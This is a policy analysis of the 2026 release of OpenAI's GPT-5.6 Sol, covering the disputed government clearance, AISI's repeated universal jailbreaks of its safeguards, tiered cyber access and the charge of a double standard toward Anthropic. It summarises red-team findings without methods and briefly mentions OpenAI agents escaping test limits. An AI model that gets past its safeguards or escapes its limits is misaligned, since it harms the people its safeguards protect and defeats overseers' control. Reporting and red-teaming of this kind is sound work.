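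### The disputed clearance

On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. OpenAI announced late that night that GPT-5.6 would come out on Thursday, 9 July. (Forlini and Kahn date the clearance to 8 July, the date of the Axios article.) Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the decision followed more meetings and further testing by CAISI, and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions.

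A White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Forlini and Kahn quote the same words from a statement to CNBC. The official told Axios that any tests and meetings were voluntary, and cited an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the government had asked OpenAI to hold the model back and could drop that request without granting formal permission. OpenAI apparently faced no legal order, so the decision to launch was legally its own, but it waited for the government's answer and announced the launch within hours of getting it.

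On launch day Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He didn't say what they were, so they could have involved the safeguards, the list of partners or something else. If officials asked for stronger safeguards and got them, the government influenced the product as well as its timing, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that companies alone make such decisions.

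### What US officials knew

It is not publicly known whether US officials had AISI's results before the launch. They could have got them from OpenAI, which was meeting officials who wanted to know whether the safeguards were adequate, or through CAISI, which works closely with AISI and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with it. Neither AISI nor CAISI has said that it shared or received the Sol results, and the White House did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about them. The results have been public in the system card since 9 July.

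OpenAI's June card for the preview leaves out both AISI's jailbreaks and AISI's measurements of Sol's hacking ability, which appeared in July. If OpenAI had only wanted to avoid embarrassment, it could have published the measurements and held back the jailbreaks. The absence of both is a small clue that AISI's results were not ready for publication by 26 June, although OpenAI may already have known about some of the jailbreaks.

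Even less is known about the US government's tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has a section on CAISI's evaluation of that model's hacking ability, but neither card for GPT-5.6 has one. CAISI does not appear to have published a report on GPT-5.6 either. The day before the launch, it did publish its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on both the safeguards and the capabilities of a Chinese open-weight model.

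CAISI can test safeguards, but nobody has said whether it tested Sol's. If it did, it may well have found jailbreaks too, since AISI often needed only hours to find them. Officials would then have dropped their request knowing that experts could break the safeguards. If CAISI tested only Sol's capabilities, and officials had not seen AISI's results, they dropped the request without knowing about the model's main reported weakness.

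### Effects of the finding

The finding's main documented effects were OpenAI's repairs and its promise of further tests. If OpenAI had not published the finding, outsiders would not have had this reason to doubt the safeguards.

There is no sign that the finding delayed the release. In a memo on 25 June, Altman anticipated a general release in a couple of weeks, and OpenAI released the model 14 days later. AISI's results could have contributed to that estimate if OpenAI already had them, but Altman attributed the delay to the government.

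OpenAI also kept its overall conclusion, stating in both the June and July cards that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". By July, AISI had broken those safeguards in every round. OpenAI can argue that other barriers, such as account bans, make jailbreaks hard to exploit, but it has not explained what AISI result would have led it to conclude that the safeguards were insufficient. With a rule such as "no jailbreak that completes a long hacking task may be found in less than 40 hours", AISI's results could have delayed a launch.

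Export controls did not follow either. Forlini and Kahn saw no sign of them the day after the release, and in August OpenAI was still offering Sol to the public and promoting new versions of it. Officials have not explained why they did not impose controls. They had just spent weeks discussing the model with OpenAI and may have considered the matter closed, or they may have trusted the repairs.

### Who gets which capability

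In July, vetted users of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme could get more help than the public with tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a patch works. The July card added two conditions to the June version. Individual members had to turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, and OpenAI was taking steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and places. The card did not connect either change to AISI. The second seems closer to the US government's worries about foreign access than to anything AISI found.

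On 10 August, OpenAI divided this restricted access into two tiers of its security programme, Daybreak:

| Access | Model | Intended users | Safeguards on security work | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | Anyone | Sol's refusals and the filters around it | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | Most approved defenders | Sol's refusals, without those filters | 2.0% |
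| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved specialists in vulnerability research and exploit testing | Far fewer refusals | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue is normally for people who want to review their company's code or investigate a break-in. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes writing exploits or attacking a client's systems. In both tiers, OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors what they do and requires them to make legal declarations about their work. From 1 September, individual users also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone.

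GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra training helped on some tests but not others. The model was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to the model's shorter reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder exploitation test, although the gap narrowed when OpenAI gave both models more turns.

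GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialist model, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's internal barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI says the model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. OpenAI still rates the model High rather than Critical.

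Jailbreaks undermine this arrangement. Sol refuses 98% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's comparison even for Daybreak Blue users, who have passed OpenAI's checks. An anonymous attacker with a jailbreak like AISI's could get help from the public model that these users would be refused. However, the public model lacks GPT-5.6-Cyber's additional training, and the attacker would risk losing their account.

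The Blue tier is also vulnerable because its filters are off. Sol's refusals are the main obstacle left in the model, and OpenAI's best automated jailbreak got past them with almost no loss of ability. Security in this tier therefore depends mostly on admitting the right people and keeping others out of their accounts, which makes the hardware keys important.

On 6 August, OpenAI released a new version of Sol in ChatGPT. It gave paying users a slider to set how much effort the model put into an answer, but it had the same safeguards and High rating as the July version. OpenAI kept the July version in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. People are most likely to give a model long tasks in those two products, so AISI's most serious jailbreaks would matter most there.

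### The executive order

The White House official was citing Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order's third section tells the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Officials then have to design a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify for review. If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days to assess it.

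Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and one objection to it was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The legal publication Lawfare reported in June that the White House had called off a signing ceremony hours before the start, reportedly after calls from technology leaders including David Sacks, who later defended the Fable order. Trump signed the shorter version 12 days after the cancellation.

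The signed order addresses that objection by stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration relies on this clause when it denies having approved GPT-5.6. But the clause limits only the powers that the section creates. The government can still use its powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

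GPT-5.6 did not go through the framework because, as OpenAI's executives said when the preview began, there wasn't one yet. The company presented the staggered release as a temporary measure until officials had worked out a repeatable process. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

### Licensing in practice

Lawfare returned to the subject in October 2026 with *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. As its title indicates, the article describes the resulting system as licensing in practice, whatever the order says. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had then limited the release of GPT-5.6 when asked.

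*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes a similar argument in more detail. According to the center, officials now influence the standards a powerful model must meet, which customers get it early and when everyone else does, and companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and let companies challenge the decision in court. Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, made much the same point in Fortune, describing an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

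The administration says that companies take part voluntarily and choose their own release dates. In June, a White House official told CNN that the work was a collaboration with AI laboratories on "shared approaches", according to a report carried by Hiru News. The source who spoke to Axios about the request also denied that the government was intervening more in general, and said this was how it handled models as capable as Mythos.

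The critics are right that the preview required the government's permission, because officials approved customers one at a time, even if OpenAI agreed to that system. Their case is less certain for the public launch, because OpenAI never tried to release the model against the government's wishes and nobody knows what would have happened if it had. The Fable order shows that officials were willing to shut a model down, but they did so after a report of a jailbreak. Anthropic says it had approval for that release, so the order is poor evidence that the government punishes companies for launching without approval.

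If approval did not protect Anthropic, the arrangement also gives companies less than an ordinary licence would. A licensed business usually knows the conditions it must meet and can appeal if the authority revokes its licence. OpenAI had no published conditions to meet and no assurance against government controls after the launch.

In November, The Information reported that officials still would not disclose how the finished framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The classified test in the executive order measures how well a model can hack, while AISI's finding was about how easily people can get past the safeguards. The framework may also cover safeguards, but a developer that hasn't seen it cannot know whether the government would ask it to wait if its safeguards failed every round of testing.

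## Reactions and the charge of a double standard

OpenAI, the British government and the White House said very little about AISI's jailbreaks of Sol. Specialists who commented found them unsurprising, and several people objected instead to how differently the US government had treated OpenAI and Anthropic. It had shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow, but took no visible action over the universal jailbreaks of Sol. There is good evidence that officials were inconsistent, but very little evidence of their reasons.

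### Official responses

When Fortune asked about the finding, OpenAI pointed to its launch post, where it promises "rapid remediation" of new jailbreaks and says that "there is no such thing as perfect security". Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*, quotes OpenAI's warning that each generation of models will create "new avenues for attack and misuse". OpenAI did not explain why AISI's testers kept succeeding after each set of fixes.

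AISI's Xander Davies passed Fortune's questions to a government spokesperson, who said that AISI does not comment on companies' release decisions. That policy covers whether OpenAI should have released Sol, but it does not justify withholding how long the jailbreaks took or whether the final safeguards held.

Ministers had been similarly unwilling to comment before. In January, a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But four days after the Fable order, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster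 Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On X, Davies had also posted the system card's passage about the jailbreaks. Forlini and Kahn found his motive unclear, but updated their article the next day to say that he had posted similar passages about other models, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos. So the post was probably routine and not a protest against the release.

The White House did not immediately answer Fortune, and no later statement from it about the finding appears to be public.

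### Parliament and Congress

Forlini and Kahn quote no minister, legislator or European Union official. British ministers do not appear to have discussed the Sol jailbreaks publicly since then. On 4 September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan, by then Minister for AI, about several recent developments. The first item in its letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is the OpenAI agents that escaped their test limits in July, a separate matter from the jailbreaks.

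On 18 June, before OpenAI had previewed Sol, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to explain the Fable order. They asked for its legal basis, the technical evaluations the department had done and the criteria it was using, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The Washington Post reported that they also asked whether Anthropic's system had different capabilities from other AI tools, and wanted answers by the end of the following week. The department does not appear to have published an answer, which would have given outsiders a standard to apply to Sol three weeks later.

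In August, a group of senators complained about how the administration had handled both companies. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes the Fable order and then the limits on GPT-5.6. The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but warned of harm when its standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", as CyberScoop reported. According to MeriTalk, they asked for an unclassified statement of the current policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary.

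The senators worried mainly that customers who feared sudden interruptions would switch to Chinese open-weight models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions had nearly doubled while the controls on Anthropic were in force. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. Their complaint differs from the charge of a double standard, because a government can be unpredictable towards every company without favouring any of them.

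A week before Sol's public release, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said it undercut safety and governance worldwide.

### Specialists and the press

Margaret Cunningham, vice president of security and AI strategy at the cybersecurity company Darktrace, told Fortune that people should not treat the jailbreaks "as either catastrophic or irrelevant". She worried less about one jailbroken model than about attackers getting faster at finding flaws. Defenders still need people to decide which flaws matter, which they can patch and which they have to contain. Cunningham also works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the department that issued the Fable order.

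Her concern would remain even if Sol had no jailbreaks. Suppose a model finds 400 flaws in a week and a software maker's staff can assess and fix 20 a week. Fixing them all would take 20 weeks, and an attacker would need to find only one of the remaining flaws independently. Better safeguards on Sol would slow some attackers but would not help the staff fix flaws faster.

Stanislav Fort, who had warned that patching stops only particular attacks, thought every deployed model almost certainly has undiscovered jailbreaks. He called this "sadly true of everything, not just GPT-5.6" and described AISI's expectation of finding more jailbreaks as "the correct security posture". If Fort is right, a government has to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to act on, and in which models.

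Zvi, who wrote about the June preview before AISI's results were public, guessed that OpenAI's layers of safeguards were "robust for now". AISI's results are evidence against that guess, at least for expert attackers with inside information. He also thought that if the safeguards could tell defenders from attackers well enough, a quick release would probably make the world safer from hacking.

The finding received little press coverage. Fortune appears to have been the only large news outlet to run a separate article on it. Tarre's launch report for the trade publication IT Brief UK included OpenAI's figures for automated testing and tenfold blocking but did not mention AISI. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, led with the US government's decision to allow the release.

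The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* summarised AISI's result in one sentence, adding that OpenAI "says it addressed" the jailbreaks before the public release. That is more definite than OpenAI's wording in the system card. The newsletter also omitted that AISI expected to find more jailbreaks.

### The argument for a double standard

The argument has four steps:

1. The US government restricted Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak that unlocked some of its hacking abilities.
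2. AISI found jailbreaks of Sol that were at least as serious.
3. OpenAI released Sol anyway, and the government imposed no export controls.
4. The government therefore held Anthropic to a stricter rule than OpenAI.

The second step is probably right, judging by the published descriptions. The summary attached to an early version of Kahn's Fortune article said the Sol jailbreaks appeared "at least as severe" as Fable's, while the later text called them "potentially more severe". The later wording leaves open the possibility that they were less severe.

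Critics had already made a similar argument about GPT-5.5. In June, the commentary blog post *The Fix Was In* pointed out that a government evaluator had documented a universal jailbreak of that model more than six weeks before the order against Anthropic, yet OpenAI did not have to disable GPT-5.5 for anyone. The evaluator, AISI, is British, but it had published the result, so American officials could have read it.

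A US official answered the charge of a double standard over GPT-5.5 by telling Axios that models less capable than Mythos posed no comparable threat. That defense is harder to make for Sol, because officials had reportedly delayed its launch over its "Mythos-like" capability. Outside estimates were lower. Zvi, for example, guessed that Sol was about a third of the way from earlier models to Mythos 5 in hacking ability. If the government agreed with him, it had a reason to treat Sol more leniently, but its reason for delaying the launch looks weaker.

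Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, reposted Davies's message with the comment "good thing amazon didn’t report this one to the white house". The joke implies that the government's response depended on who reported a jailbreak and to whom, rather than on how dangerous it was.

A former AI policy adviser, whom Fortune did not name, called the uncertainty damaging. The adviser said recent events potentially raised the question of whether the United States was applying an inconsistent standard to different laboratories, "intentional or not". This stops short of an accusation of favouritism, since the inconsistency could be unintentional.

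Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a broader complaint to Fortune's Beatrice Nolan at a United Nations summit on AI. He said the lack of transparency and clear rules for releasing models in the United States was confusing businesses and making it hard for them to plan. Smith was not necessarily alleging a double standard, since a company choosing a model for its products would have the same difficulty if officials treated every developer equally but never explained their rules. Microsoft is a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so it had a commercial interest in clearer rules.

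### The replies

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the government restricted Sol too, delaying its public release by 13 days. Fable 5 was unavailable for a little over 18 days, so the two restrictions were fairly close in length. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the intervention over GPT-5.6 "mirrored" the earlier one.

The measures themselves were much less alike. Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using, while OpenAI had advance notice and kept Sol available to approved partners throughout the delay. The government's request also came before AISI's results were public. The request shows that OpenAI also faced scrutiny, but it is evidence of how officials respond to jailbreaks only if they already knew about AISI's.

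A second reply is that OpenAI had worked on AISI's reported jailbreaks before the public could use Sol, while Fable 5 was on sale with Amazon's jailbreak still working. This is a good reason to treat the cases differently if OpenAI's repairs worked, which is still unknown. The government had its own specialists test Anthropic's repair before lifting the controls on Fable 5, but nobody has reported a similar test of OpenAI's repairs. Anthropic also had much less time to make repairs before the order than OpenAI had before launching Sol.

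The findings also reached officials differently. Amazon's chief executive spoke to the treasury secretary about a model that was already public, while AISI reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI, which included them in a long technical document. Busy officials may well react faster to a call from a chief executive. That explains the difference in reaction but doesn't justify it, because a jailbreak is equally dangerous whoever reports it. It also explains little after 10 July, because Fortune had asked the White House about AISI's finding by then.

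Stan reports that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the GPT-5.6 review. All three had also dealt with Fable 5, so a change of decision-makers does not explain the difference either.

### Inconsistency and motive

Whether the government was inconsistent depends on the rule it was trying to follow. It has not published one, but outsiders can compare possible rules with its decisions:

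| Model | Jailbreak at issue | Availability | US government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Universal, found by AISI | Public | No export controls |
| Fable 5 | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Public | Export controls |
| Mythos 5 | None needed; fewer safeguards | Vetted partners | Export controls |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | None needed; fewer safeguards | Vetted professionals | No export controls |
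| GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal, found by AISI | Public after a preview | Limited preview requested; no export controls |

A rule of restricting any model with a serious jailbreak does not explain the difference in treatment, because it would have covered GPT-5.5 and probably Sol. A rule based on hacking ability alone does not easily explain the treatment of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios reported in June that this model had done slightly better on CyberGym than Mythos 5, which scored 83.8%, and that it was unclear why OpenAI could go ahead with it while Anthropic was fighting export controls. But CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws, so Mythos 5 may still have been better at finding new ones.

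The decisions fit better with a rule that the government must be satisfied with the safeguards before the public gets a model close to Mythos in ability. That would explain the controls on Fable 5, the delay to Sol and the lack of controls on the weaker GPT-5.5. It does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, though the reported suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos might. This explanation also assumes that officials were satisfied with Sol's safeguards in July, and they have not said why they were.

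The evidence therefore shows that officials treated the companies unequally and did not explain their standard. It does not rule out a consistent standard or show which decision was the mistake. Officials could have treated the companies equally by restricting both models or neither. Zvi thought the White House had misunderstood what was worrying about Fable 5, which would make leaving both alone the fairer course. Someone who thinks the Fable order was justified could argue instead that officials should have held Sol back until AISI stopped finding jailbreaks.

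The administration's motive is harder to establish. Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, called the Fable order "simply cartoonish" but could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security, according to the law firm Steptoe. The essay *Fables* argues that the staged release of GPT-5.6 shows the administration had adopted a more general principle than hostility to Anthropic's models. That does not rule out hostility, because an export control order with no timetable was far harsher than the voluntary arrangement with OpenAI.

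Officials had grounds for distrusting Anthropic after the dispute over who could use Mythos. Distrust based on a company's past conduct is different from a wish to punish it or to help a competitor, though any of the three could lead to the same harsh order.

The difference in treatment is only modest evidence of bias because it has many other possible causes. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that officials were biased against Anthropic at 30%. If bias would produce this difference 90% of the time, and the other causes would produce it 50% of the time, that estimate should rise to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would leave a good deal of doubt.

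Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the government, such as messages between officials, sworn testimony or the evaluations behind each decision. Jeffrey Kessler defended the Commerce Department's procedure in his answers to Congress in July, S&P Global reported, but a lawful procedure can still be used selectively.
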